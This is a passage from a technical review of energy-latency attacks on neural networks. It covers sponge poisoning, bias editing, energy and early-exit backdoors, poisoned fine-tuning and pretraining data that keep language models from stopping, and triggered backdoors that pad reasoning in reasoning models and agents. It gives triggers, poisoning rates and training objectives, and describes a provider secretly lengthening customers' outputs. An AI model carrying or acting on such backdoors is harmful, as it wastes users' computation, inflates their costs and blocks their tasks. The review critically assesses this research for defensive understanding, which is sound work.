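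The phones' other readings make this look less certain. Wang and colleagues also logged the current and voltage at the battery. For MobileNetV3 on the newer phone, average power rose by about 12%, from 6.3 to 7.1 watts, during the main part of the run, but the most strongly poisoned network finished that part about 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time gives only about 2% more energy, far less than the battery percentages suggest. For MobileNetV2, the power reading fell slightly and the run time hardly changed. Small differences are hard to interpret because Android reports the battery level in whole percentage points and the newer phone slowed down when it got hot.

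The experiment doesn't show how much zero-skipping took place on these processors either. Wang and colleagues point to a different phone chip, Samsung's Exynos 9820, as evidence that mobile hardware does it. That chip went from 2.1 to 6.9 trillion operations per second when three quarters of a network's weights were zero. But weights stay fixed after training, and sponge poisoning is designed to fill in zeros among the activations, which change with each image. The attack would therefore remove little of the savings on a chip that skips only zero weights.

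### Editing a finished network

SkipSponge alters a network that has already been trained, so the attacker doesn't need to control training. Each neuron adds a constant, called its bias, to its sum before applying ReLU. Raising the bias pushes more of the sums above zero, so the neuron fires more often. Te Lintelo and colleagues raised selected biases and kept only the changes that increased energy use without lowering accuracy too much. The attacker needs the network's weights and a small sample of data, less than 1% of the training set, to see how the neurons normally behave. Someone could download a popular network, edit it and upload it again, or an employee could alter a company's own model.

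Which attack wastes more energy depends on the network. Over 15 tests, SkipSponge raised the energy ratio by 1.4% to 13.1%, and sponge poisoning raised it by 0.1% to 38.6%. Sponge poisoning raised it more on the six classifiers of colour images. The gap was widest for VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where SkipSponge added 3.3% and sponge poisoning 38.6%. The network's accuracy fell from 55% to 50% with SkipSponge and to 44% with sponge poisoning.

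SkipSponge did better in the other nine tests, which covered two classifiers of handwritten digits and all the networks that produce images. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, used 13.1% more energy on handwritten digits after SkipSponge and 4.4% more after sponge poisoning. SkipSponge also kept the pictures closer to those of the clean networks, because it makes only small changes to the victim's own network. Sponge poisoning trains a network from scratch, so the network can produce quite different pictures that still look realistic.

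SkipSponge is also harder to detect by counting firing neurons. Sponge poisoning raised the share of firing neurons in every layer of a VGG16 network, to above 99% in some layers. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and often added only a few percentage points in the others. Most of the extra energy came from the first layers, where a single bias affects many activations. However, an energy increase of a few percent is a small gain for an attacker who already has access to the weights.

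### Extra energy only when a trigger is present

All of these attacks raise energy use on every input, so the owner could in principle notice the difference at any time. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) restricted the increase to images that carry a trigger. The training objective rewards high energy use on these images, low energy use on clean ones, and correct answers on both. The attacker controls the training and adds the trigger to less than 5% of the images.

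The attack increased energy use very little, although the paper describes it as highly effective. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average energy ratio was 86.3% on clean images and 87.3% on triggered ones, or about 1.2% more energy. Across two networks and two datasets, the gap never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more in the worst case, MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet. The clean network classified 72.7% of images correctly, while the backdoored one classified 69.4% of clean images and 60.7% of triggered ones correctly.

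An attacker could have done as well on ResNet-18 without changing how it was trained. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) had found that images with flat, uniform surfaces make many neurons fire. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues fed such images to their clean networks for comparison. The clean ResNet-18 reached 88.5% on CIFAR-10, more than the backdoored one averaged on triggered images. The backdoor worked better than uniform images on MobileNetV2, and its triggered images look far more natural than a flat patch of colour.

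The attack also had little room to increase energy use. The clean ResNet-18 in this study already had a ratio of 0.866 on CIFAR-10, so its ceiling was 1.15. Cinà and colleagues had measured a ratio of 0.749 for a network of the same design on the same images, which gave a ceiling of 1.34. Differences like this between two clean networks are larger than the whole effect of the energy backdoor and make it hard for an owner to know what energy use is normal.

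### Networks that can stop early

Attacks can have a larger effect on networks that vary how many layers they use for each input. An early-exit network has small classifiers attached at several points along its stack of layers. When one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network stops there and skips the remaining layers. An easy picture may need only the first block of layers, while a hard one goes through all of them.

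Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor for such networks and described it in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*. Their objective trains every exit to classify clean images correctly. On images with the trigger, it trains the early exits to spread their confidence evenly over all the classes, so no class reaches the threshold and the network keeps computing. They assume the attacker controls the training, and they put the trigger on 5%, 10% or 15% of the training data.

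They tested networks based on three standard designs, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Triggered images went through 2.9 to 4.6 blocks of layers on average. For comparison, they tested two ordinary backdoors, which are designed to change the network's answer but not how much computation it uses. Triggered images in those networks exited after 1.0 to 1.1 blocks, because an ordinary backdoor makes the network confident in the wrong answer. On clean images, the new backdoored networks stayed close to untampered ones in accuracy and computation, so an owner who tested with clean images would notice little difference.

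This attack makes the network run more layers, so it wastes energy on any processor, including those that don't skip zeros. At worst, every triggered image goes through all the layers, which takes about as much computation as a network without early exits. But early exits can reduce computation several-fold, so the attacker can remove a larger saving than in most of the zero-skipping tests. Gu and colleagues mention a version of sponge poisoning that both prevents early exits and increases the energy each layer uses.

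### From a simulated chip to other hardware

The evidence for sponge poisoning comes mainly from a simulator that counts arithmetic operations and memory accesses, assigns each an amount of energy and leaves out multiplications by zero. Anyone can verify that a poisoned network has more firing neurons by counting them. The extra energy a real chip would use is less certain, because it depends on how well the chip saves energy on zeros. Cinà and colleagues also infer longer response times from the additional operations, but they report results only for energy and accuracy. Te Lintelo and colleagues used an extended version of the same simulator, so their similar figures confirm what the attack does to networks but add little about physical chips.

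Hardware that doesn't skip zeros has no saving for the attack to remove, so the main argument for the attack no longer applies. Most large models run on GPUs, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip zeros at arbitrary positions. With such software, a GPU does exactly as many multiplications for a poisoned network as for a clean one.

Its power use could still change a little, because the electrical activity in a chip depends on the numbers passing through it. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that GPU power rose as researchers removed rows and columns of zeros from a matrix. The increase depended less on the values than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises later experiments by Gregersen and colleagues,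 who changed GPU power by almost 40% only by changing the numbers. The run time stayed the same in their main tests.

A poisoned network would therefore plausibly draw somewhat more power on a GPU without running slower. But the researchers in these experiments could choose matrices with extreme patterns, and a trained network's activations are probably much less extreme. None of the papers on poisoned networks discussed here measured the networks' power draw on a GPU, and sponge examples had made no reliably measurable difference to image classifiers on GPUs.

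### Whether it carries over to language models

In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list the work of Cinà and colleagues among attacks on language models, and describe sponge poisoning as a backdoor, added in training, that makes the model's output longer. The original paper doesn't support this description, since its experiments cover only image classifiers, whose output has a fixed length. The attack also needs no trigger and affects every input, so it isn't a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues suggest a triggered version for later work. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and colleagues correctly connect the attack to zeros and hardware. Readers who see only the passage on language models might mistake 1.57, an increase in simulated energy per image, for an increase in output tokens.

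The original attack could in principle still work on a language model by raising the energy used per token, but most current language models produce very few exact zeros. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they mostly use SiLU and GELU, which are smoother than ReLU and usually turn negative inputs into small nonzero numbers. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU in their image networks with a variant that also lets small negative values through, energy use on the simulated chip rose close to the maximum without any attack, leaving sponge poisoning almost no room to increase it further. They also cite work in favour of using ReLU in language models, and a model built that way would be more exposed.

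Some operators have their software treat a language model's smallest activations as zero, which often barely changes the model's answers. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes serving systems that use these sparse activations to save computation and memory. Tampered training might also reduce that saving, but the objective of Cinà and colleagues is a poor fit because it rewards non-zero activations, and nearly all activations in these models are already non-zero before the software zeroes the small ones. The papers discussed here don't test sponge poisoning on such a system.

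Even a successful attack of this kind would face the same limit. If skipping saved a language model 40% of its energy, losing the entire saving would raise the energy per token by a factor of 1.67. An attacker can increase total energy use far more by making the model write longer outputs.

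## Training a language model not to stop

To train a language model to produce longer outputs, an attacker has to change when the model stops. Models learn when to stop as they learn to choose any other token. Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with a finished response, followed directly by the stop token, and training raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the example. The model has no separate rule for how long an answer should be, but after many thousands of examples it gives the stop token a high probability wherever its own text looks like the end of an answer.

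The longest examples in the fine-tuning data strongly influence how long a model's outputs can get. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four open and four commercial models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. The models wrote about 2,000 words at most, although their output limits allowed more. For requests above 10,000 words, the average output got shorter because the models refused more often.

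To find the cause, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same 180,000 chat examples, which excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The second version contained 98% of the examples and the third 99.9%, so restoring less than 2% of the data doubled the model's maximum output length. The researchers then added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the ordinary data, and models trained on this mixture wrote more than 10,000 words without losing quality.

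Models can exceed the bound, most easily when the text follows a simple pattern. Gao and colleagues tested plain requests for huge outputs. GPT-3.5 usually refused or stopped early, but when asked to count to 2,000 or more, it continued to its limit of 4,096 tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged over 3,000 tokens on the counting requests. Neither model was trained on poisoned data.

Bai and colleagues wanted models that could write long articles. Two months later, Gao and colleagues used the same link between the length of training examples and the length of output for an attack, which they describe as the first to cause denial of service in language models through data poisoning. They studied an attacker who contributes data, one who publishes a model, and one who publishes an agent (a language model that works in repeated steps, calling tools and reading their results).

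### One poisoned example in ten

The data contributor uses a commercial fine-tuning service. OpenAI's service required at least ten examples, so Gao and colleagues uploaded nine ordinary ones and one that taught the model to produce a very long continuation. This cost under $1. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on ten ordinary examples.

They then sent 100 requests of the same kind as the poisoned example. GPT-4o averaged 489 tokens after the ordinary fine-tuning and 16,384 after the poisoned one, 33.5 times as many. GPT-4o mini went from 584 to 16,384 tokens, 28 times as many. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models were hard to tell from the others. On one set of instructions, GPT-4 judged GPT-4o's responses and gave them an average of 9.4 out of 10 both with and without the poison, and their average length changed only from 321 to 316 tokens.

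These two models could write at most 16,384 tokens in one response. The average equals that maximum, so all 100 outputs must have reached it, and the size of the factor depends as much on OpenAI's limit as on the attack. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the factor for the same poisoned GPT-4o would have been 8.4 instead of 33.5.

The poisoned model's responses to other kinds of requests for long output, such as articles and source code, stayed about the same length as before. This helps to hide the attack, but waste occurs only when someone sends a matching request. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker releases the customised model to other people and then sends those requests. The attacker therefore faces much the same problem as someone who attacks with prompts.

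One example could teach the model to continue a pattern, but not to write at length about a subject. When the researchers used a long article as the poisoned example, the output averaged only 1,433 tokens, even on the exact request from the training data. With source code, it averaged 157 tokens. Using three or five poisoned examples among the ten didn't help in either case. *LongWriter*, which did teach models to write long articles, included 6,000 long examples in its training mixture.

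Repetitive output is much easier for a person to spot than a long article, and software can detect it too. In a comparison of defences, *PD³F* (2025) reports that a check on the model's output caught this attack in every test on three small open models. The equivalent check on the input never caught it, presumably because the requests look harmless.

The single poisoned example made up a tenth of the training data, but a real contributor might supply one example out of thousands. Gao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples in this test but kept the total at ten, so they didn't measure how much adding ordinary data would weaken the attack.

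### A published model with a trigger

A model publisher can plant a backdoor that works on any kind of request. Gao and colleagues tested this on four open models, poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning examples. One group of attacks changed only the data, to teach the model to write very long continuations. Another group also changed the training objective to make the stop token less likely.

The table gives average output lengths on WizardLM, a set of varied instructions. The output limit was again 16,384 tokens. The third column shows the attack that changed the objective, and the fourth shows the range over three attacks that changed only the data.

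| Model | Clean model, trigger present | Poisoned, no trigger | Data changed, trigger present | Objective also changed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 135 | 133 | 3,913–4,533 | 16,384 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 117 | 147 | 3,024–4,383 | 13,658 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 153 | 164 | 5,080–8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 125 | 137 | 8,500–9,636 | 16,384 |

The clean models wrote short answers even when the request contained the trigger phrase, so the phrase alone did not cause the long outputs. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' quality scores stayed within 0.2 points of the clean models' on a ten-point scale. On Llama-2-7B, attacks that also controlled the training objective produced outputs almost four times as long as attacks through data alone.

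The averages for the two models that fell short of the limit are harder to interpret. Llama-2-13B would average about 13,658 tokens if one triggered response in six ended normally and the rest hit the limit. It could also reach that average if more responses ended before the limit, but only after many thousands of tokens. For an operator, the backdoor would be unreliable in the first case but very consistent in the second.

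Gao and colleagues report that the poisoned models' responses were 106.8 times as long with the trigger as without it on WizardLM, and 141.5 times as long on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Triggered responses averaged about 15,500 tokens on both sets. The factor was higher on MT-Bench because the untriggered responses were shorter there, averaging 110 tokens instead of 145.

Poisoning more of the training examples did not improve the attack. On Llama-2-7B, poisoning 0.1% of the examples and changing the training objective was enough to make every triggered request reach the output limit. At 10%, the model's ordinary answers on WizardLM grew to 392 tokens, about three times their normal length, which an operator tracking average output could notice. An attacker who controls the objective therefore has good reason to poison few examples.

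An attacker who can tamper with a finished model may not need to interfere with its training, since *BitHydra* makes models use more computation during inference by altering their stored weights.

### Agents that get stuck

Gao and colleagues tested agents that write and run Python programs, operate a computer's command line, or shop on a website. The trigger makes the programming and command-line agents start something that doesn't finish. It makes the shopping agent choose a product it cannot buy, which the attacker must have placed on the website beforehand.

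With 1% of their training examples poisoned, the coding agents took the attacker's chosen action in 100% of triggered tests. On requests without the trigger, they solved nearly the same share of programming problems as before. The command-line agents took the chosen action in 90% of tests with the smaller of two models and 100% with the larger. For the shopping agents, the rates were 97% and 100%.

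However, the command-line and shopping agents needed far more poisoned data, with the attack in one of every five training examples. When the researchers reduced this to 5% on the larger model, success fell to 80% for the command line and 75% for shopping. A publisher who controls the whole dataset can poison a fifth of it, but someone who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset cannot. The test sets also seem to have been small. The reported percentages, such as 83.3% and 97.2% for shopping, would fit a few dozen tasks, so one or two tasks could account for a difference of several points.

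These percentages also don't measure how much computing the attacks waste. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent took the chosen action, and they did not report how many tokens or how much time or energy it then used. A language model writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish, so an agent stuck in this way could use less GPU time than one that is working normally. It would still block the user's task and occupy the machine that runs the program, but a time limit on the tool would solve both problems. The shopping agent could use more GPU time, because the model has to produce more output for each new attempt to buy the product, and this can add up over many steps.

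The agent tests are better evidence that training can make an agent unavailable than that it can make an agent expensive.

### Newer models and a closing service

All the models in these experiments are old. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the rest in 2024, before reasoning models became common. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that researchers studying resource consumption usually compare sizes within one model family and rarely examine how the problem changes from one generation to the next.

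The age of the models affects how many times longer the outputs become. An output of 16,384 tokens is over a hundred times the normal length for a model that usually writes 135, but may be only a few times the normal length for a current reasoning model. Current models can also write far more than 2,000 tokens without any poisoning, which removes one of the original reasons for the attack. But their output limits are often higher, so each response that fails to stop could waste more computation.

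The closest recent work on poisoned fine-tuning data is *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned four 2025 models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to summarise texts either briefly or at length. They poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary, so that a trigger would make the model write a long one. Their attacker controls only the fine-tuning data, unlike the publisher in the earlier study.

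The triggered summaries of legal cases were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as the same model's brief summaries, and those of news articles were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, the trigger changed the length by less than 7%. The difference between the two datasets roughly follows the training examples, so in these newer models, too, the length of the output depended on the length of the examples. The long legal summaries in the training data averaged 157 tokens and the brief ones 30, a ratio of about five, while the ratio for news was about three.

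Unlike in the 2024 attack, the models still stopped. The triggered summaries stayed faithful to the source and looked like what a user would get by asking for more detail. If the brief legal summaries were close to the 30-token examples, the triggered ones were only around 200 tokens long. The waste per request is tiny compared with 16,384 tokens, but it is much harder to notice, and an ordinary output limit would not cut it off.

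Li and colleagues also tested a second version that does not need an attacker to send the trigger. Its trigger was a common way of asking for a short summary, so honest users would activate the backdoor by accident when they wanted a short answer. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries when the same request was worded differently. Clean models showed some of this effect, but much less.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the GPT-4o experiment. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it also excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that Gao and colleagues attacked, along with all models that customers fine-tuned from them.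 Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of the same two versions, plans to retire its deployments on 31 March 2027.

OpenAI's notice does not mention poisoning, so the closure is not evidence of a response to the attack. But it makes the best-known result hard to repeat, because outsiders can no longer spend a dollar to test whether one example in ten has the same effect on a current OpenAI model. The closure doesn't affect people who fine-tune open models on their own hardware and publish the results, as the model publisher does.

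None of the papers discussed here repeats either of the 2024 attacks on a large commercial model from 2025 or 2026. Judging by the work on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the underlying weakness probably remains, at least in models of up to 12 billion weights.

### Poison in the pretraining text

An attacker who could poison pretraining data by publishing web pages would not need to use a fine-tuning service or publish a model of their own. The main question is how many pages they would need.

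Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models are safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

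The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for a model with 13 billion weights.

The backdoor made the models write gibberish when they saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict. They did not measure how long the gibberish went on or how much computation it took, so their result bears on whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through web text, but not on how much computation the backdoor could waste. In its own summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

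The study also tested dilution by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned data that made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. As the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than their share of the data. If the same holds for output length, a contributor's few examples could matter even in a large dataset. The GPT-4o test doesn't show that one poisoned example would be enough, because its dataset contained only nine others.

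A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive the later stages of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Later training could be a bigger obstacle for an attack on stopping than for most others, because models learn when to stop during fine-tuning. A developer's clean examples would all show the model stopping normally, though none would contain the trigger.

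Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on only clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor, which made an agent run the attacker's command, survived. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, did so on 13.1%.

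That much poison is about 100 million tokens, around 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Some attacks still worked when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. The success rate rose with model size, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

These results make it plausible that someone could use web text to plant a backdoor that makes a model waste computation. But running a command and failing to stop are different behaviours, and neither study measured output length. A direct test would pretrain a model on text that teaches very long continuations after a trigger, fine-tune it on clean examples, then count the tokens it writes after the trigger.

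## Backdoors that lengthen reasoning but keep answers correct

Extra reasoning is harder to recognise as a fault than endless repetition, because people expect a reasoning model to write a lot before it answers. Each new token depends on everything written so far, so the model can build on its intermediate steps. Even a sound model's reasoning includes false starts, second methods and checks of finished steps, and a check that catches a mistake looks like one that only confirms a result.

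A backdoor that adds more checks is therefore hard to spot, as long as the model still stops and gives the right answer. A cruder kind of backdoor keeps the model from ever answering. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made four reasoning models repeatedly go back over steps they had finished. Every triggered response ran to the test limit of 4,000 tokens.

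### BadReasoner

In BadReasoner, the July 2025 backdoor for published models, Yi and colleagues gave the trigger several strengths to make the amount of extra reasoning adjustable. To build the training data, they took correct worked solutions and had another language model add a set number of redundant checks. They used 100 ordinary examples, 100 with one extra check and a weak trigger, and 100 with two extra checks and a stronger trigger. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the original solutions without triggers.

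The researchers tested each model on 100 questions per dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the clean version of DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 130 tokens when the question contained the stronger trigger, while the backdoored version averaged 458, or 3.5 times as many. On Math-500, a harder set, the averages were 266 and 859 tokens, a 3.2-fold increase. Without the trigger, the two versions wrote answers of about the same length. The models also learned how trigger strength relates to reasoning length. When the researchers trained them on three strengths and tested a fourth, the reasoning grew longer again.

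Accuracy also rose, from 61% to 80% on GSM8K and from 28% to 64% on Math-500. Yi and colleagues suggest that even checks that look redundant improve a model's answers. But they also present the attack as purely a way to waste resources, which is hard to reconcile with the Math-500 result. Many customers would willingly pay for 593 extra tokens if they more than doubled the number of correct answers.

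Part of the gain comes from the choice of baseline. The 28% is the clean model's score on questions containing the trigger, which that model was not trained to respond to. Without the trigger it scored 38%, although a ten-point difference on 100 questions could be chance. A fairer comparison uses the backdoored model both times. It scored 45% with 254 tokens without the trigger and 64% with 859 tokens when the trigger was present, which is still a gain of 19 points.

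### Models that had already lost most of their reasoning

The effect of fine-tuning on the models seems to explain the rest. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same DeepSeek models without training them further. The table compares their results on the harder mathematics problems with those of Yi and colleagues.

| Model | As released | Fine-tuned on clean examples, no trigger | Backdoored, stronger trigger |
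|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.2%, 4,026 tokens | 38%, 272 tokens | 64%, 859 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 94.3%, 3,557 tokens | 49%, 233 tokens | 76%, 871 tokens |

Fine-tuning on clean examples had cut the models' reasoning by more than 90% and their accuracy by about half. The worked solutions in the training data were mostly under 500 tokens long, so the models learned to write short ones. The trigger restored some of the lost reasoning, but the 7B model still wrote only about a fifth as much as the released version. A developer who switched from the released version to the backdoored one would pay less and get many more wrong answers.

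On GSM8K, the triggered model looks almost normal. With the stronger trigger, the backdoored model scored 80% with an average of 458 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested the released 7B model on 50 GSM8K questions as a baseline for their deadlock attack, and it scored 80% with an average of 525 tokens.

A model can learn to be brief and stay accurate, so short reasoning alone doesn't explain the damage. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, a 2025 paper on efficient reasoning, trained a 7B model from the R1 family with a penalty on length. One version scored 91.9% on GSM8K with 139 tokens, whereas the clean model of Yi and colleagues scored 64% with 150. Wu and colleagues also trained a 7B model for brevity, and it scored 93.4% on MATH-500 with 1,008 tokens. Both methods reward correct answers. Yi and colleagues' model instead imitated a few hundred short solutions, which apparently removed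 useful reasoning along with the padding.

Differences in the studies' prompts, marking and number of questions could explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain 50 points. BadReasoner's own results contain another sign of damage. On CoT-Flan, a mixed set of reasoning questions, the clean version of QwQ-32B scored 52% without a trigger and the backdoored version scored 86%. Planting a backdoor shouldn't improve ordinary answers that much, so the clean fine-tuning, which was supposed to leave the model intact, had probably harmed it.

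### BadThink

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change only some of the fine-tuning data, for example by contributing to a public dataset. The trigger is an ordinary-sounding instruction in unusual wording. If a plug-in or prompt template contained it, honest users would set off the backdoor themselves. The poisoned examples place a long passage of filler before the correct reasoning. Another language model wrote the filler to read like fluent mathematical thinking without contributing any steps towards the answer.

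The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and used two lengths of filler, one twice as long as the other. The table shows the results for the longer filler. Each factor is the number of reasoning tokens divided by the number in a clean run.

| Model | MATH-500: factor | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: factor | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 17.6 | −37% | 62.6 | −82% |
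| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 14.9 | −8% | 63.9 | −5% |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 10.7 | −9% | 51.3 | −27% |
| Light-R1-7B | 16.4 | −23% | 57.4 | −86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 17.1 | 0% | 54.8 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 12.1 | −8% | 59.6 | 0% |

The abstract says that the attack preserves the final answers, but this is roughly true only of the two largest models. The negative numbers reported for accuracy are almost certainly losses, because the paper describes similar numbers elsewhere as degradation, even though by its formula a negative number would mean that accuracy improved.

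Each test used only 15 questions, and many of the percentages would fit a change in one or two answers, such as a loss of 7.69%, which is one in 13. Liu and colleagues also removed outliers and "degenerate traces" from the runs. That could make the attack look more reliable than it is, since a broken response is one way it can fail.

The attacker largely sets the amplification factor through the length of the filler. With the shorter filler, the factors on GSM8K were 30 to 40 instead of 51 to 64, and much shorter fillers gave factors of about 4 to 14. The factors are also large partly because the clean responses are short. In the paper's example for the 32B model, a clean response has about 300 tokens, while a triggered one has about 10,000 and uses an estimated 26 times the energy. But 10,000 tokens is only about three times the response length that Wu and colleagues measured for the released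 32B model on MATH-500.

To see whether the filler stood out, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell clean reasoning from triggered reasoning by stylistic features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler version of the attack, which repeated the original reasoning, was easier to detect, at 89%. These scores would fit a test set of only nine or 18 samples, so the difference may reflect only a few responses. The classifier also did not use total length. In almost every test, the triggered reasoning was more than twice as long as the clean reasoning, so a token count would have worked far better for anyone who knew the normal length.

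### Later backdoors of this kind

*SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its trigger is a realistic pop-up notification. The training rewarded long reasoning when the pop-up was visible and penalised it when it wasn't. On web tasks, the average response of a model with 3 billion weights grew 4.6-fold, from 158 tokens to 722. Response time and energy use rose by only about two-thirds, perhaps because the model has to process the screenshot however much it writes.

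The effect on accuracy varied by task. On web tasks, the backdoored model chose the right action 63.1% of the time without the pop-up and 49.3% with it. The pop-up itself probably caused some of that drop, since the original model's accuracy also fell, from 67.5% to 60.5%. On desktop and phone tasks, accuracy changed by about two points. In a trial on a real ticket website, the pop-up increased the time to buy a train ticket from 9.0 to 15.5 seconds. The delay could matter when tickets sell out quickly, but the attacker first has to get the pop-up onto a page that the victim's agent visits.

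The provider can also be the attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, fine-tuned models to write much more after a trigger that a dishonest provider would secretly add to customers' requests. The trigger lengthened the visible answers, not hidden reasoning. Average accuracy on 500 science questions was 77.3%, against 77.9% for the clean models, so customers would have paid for much more text without getting more accurate answers. But an AI judge rated only 25% of the lengthened responses as natural.

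In the most extreme case, the output grew 720-fold. The test capped output at 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers can't have averaged more than six tokens. Chen and colleagues also tried a hidden instruction to explain more, which needs no training. It made responses at least ten times as long, and the judge rated 97% of them as natural. A provider who already controls the instructions has little reason to plant a backdoor.

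### Overthinking that nobody planted

Reasoning models also write more than they need when nobody has tampered with them. One cause is the way developers train them. In a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

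advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Length doesn't appear in the formula, but training can still encourage longer responses. On hard questions, trying a second method or checking the work makes a correct answer more likely, so the model can learn these habits. It uses the same weights on easy questions, where the habits only add length.

Wu and colleagues studied questions that a model could already solve when this training began. If every response in a group is right, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so these questions provide no training signal. The model's responses to them still grew longer. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open another round of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard questions. The researchers conclude that patterns learned on hard questions carry over to easy ones. The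 two trends occurred together, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Responses also grew longer when the model learned by imitating worked examples.

Several recent studies have tried to measure how much of this reasoning is unnecessary. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after they had settled on their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers cut off finished reasoning after each step, had the model answer repeatedly from that point, and looked for the earliest point with the highest accuracy. They count the reasoning after that point as redundant, and any fall in accuracy between there and the end as damage. The method probably overstates the damage somewhat, because the highest of many noisy measurements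 tends to be too high by chance.

More reasoning can make answers less accurate, though. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found cases in which a model reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy typically rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls.

Measurements like these depend on hindsight, because a check that finds no error looks useless only after it has run. The figures therefore show how much a perfect stopping rule could save, and any real rule would probably save less.

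*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper presents this as confirmation that the extra computation was largely unproductive, but the same pattern could appear even if every extra token helped, because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

Operators can also lengthen reasoning by accident. Many quantise their models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that this makes models hesitate and change direction more often. Discouraging the words that mark hesitation shortened the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

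A long response is weak evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues point out that normal length varies substantially between questions and between models. Customers also can't see how long the response would have been on an honest service. With BadReasoner, a developer judging by length alone would have found the original 7B model more suspicious than the backdoored one.

### A test for waste

It is easier to test for waste than for intent. Extra tokens are waste if they bring no gain in accuracy on questions of the same difficulty. The simplest way to keep the difficulty constant is to give the same model the same questions with and without the suspected cause. If accuracy does rise, the price of the improvement is:

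extra tokens per additional correct answer = increase in average tokens / increase in the share of correct answers

The test needs enough questions to separate a real gain from luck. With 100 questions and scores around 60%, two independent runs can differ by 13 points by chance alone. The next table applies the test to BadReasoner. It compares each backdoored model with itself and averages over all five models, which reduces noise.

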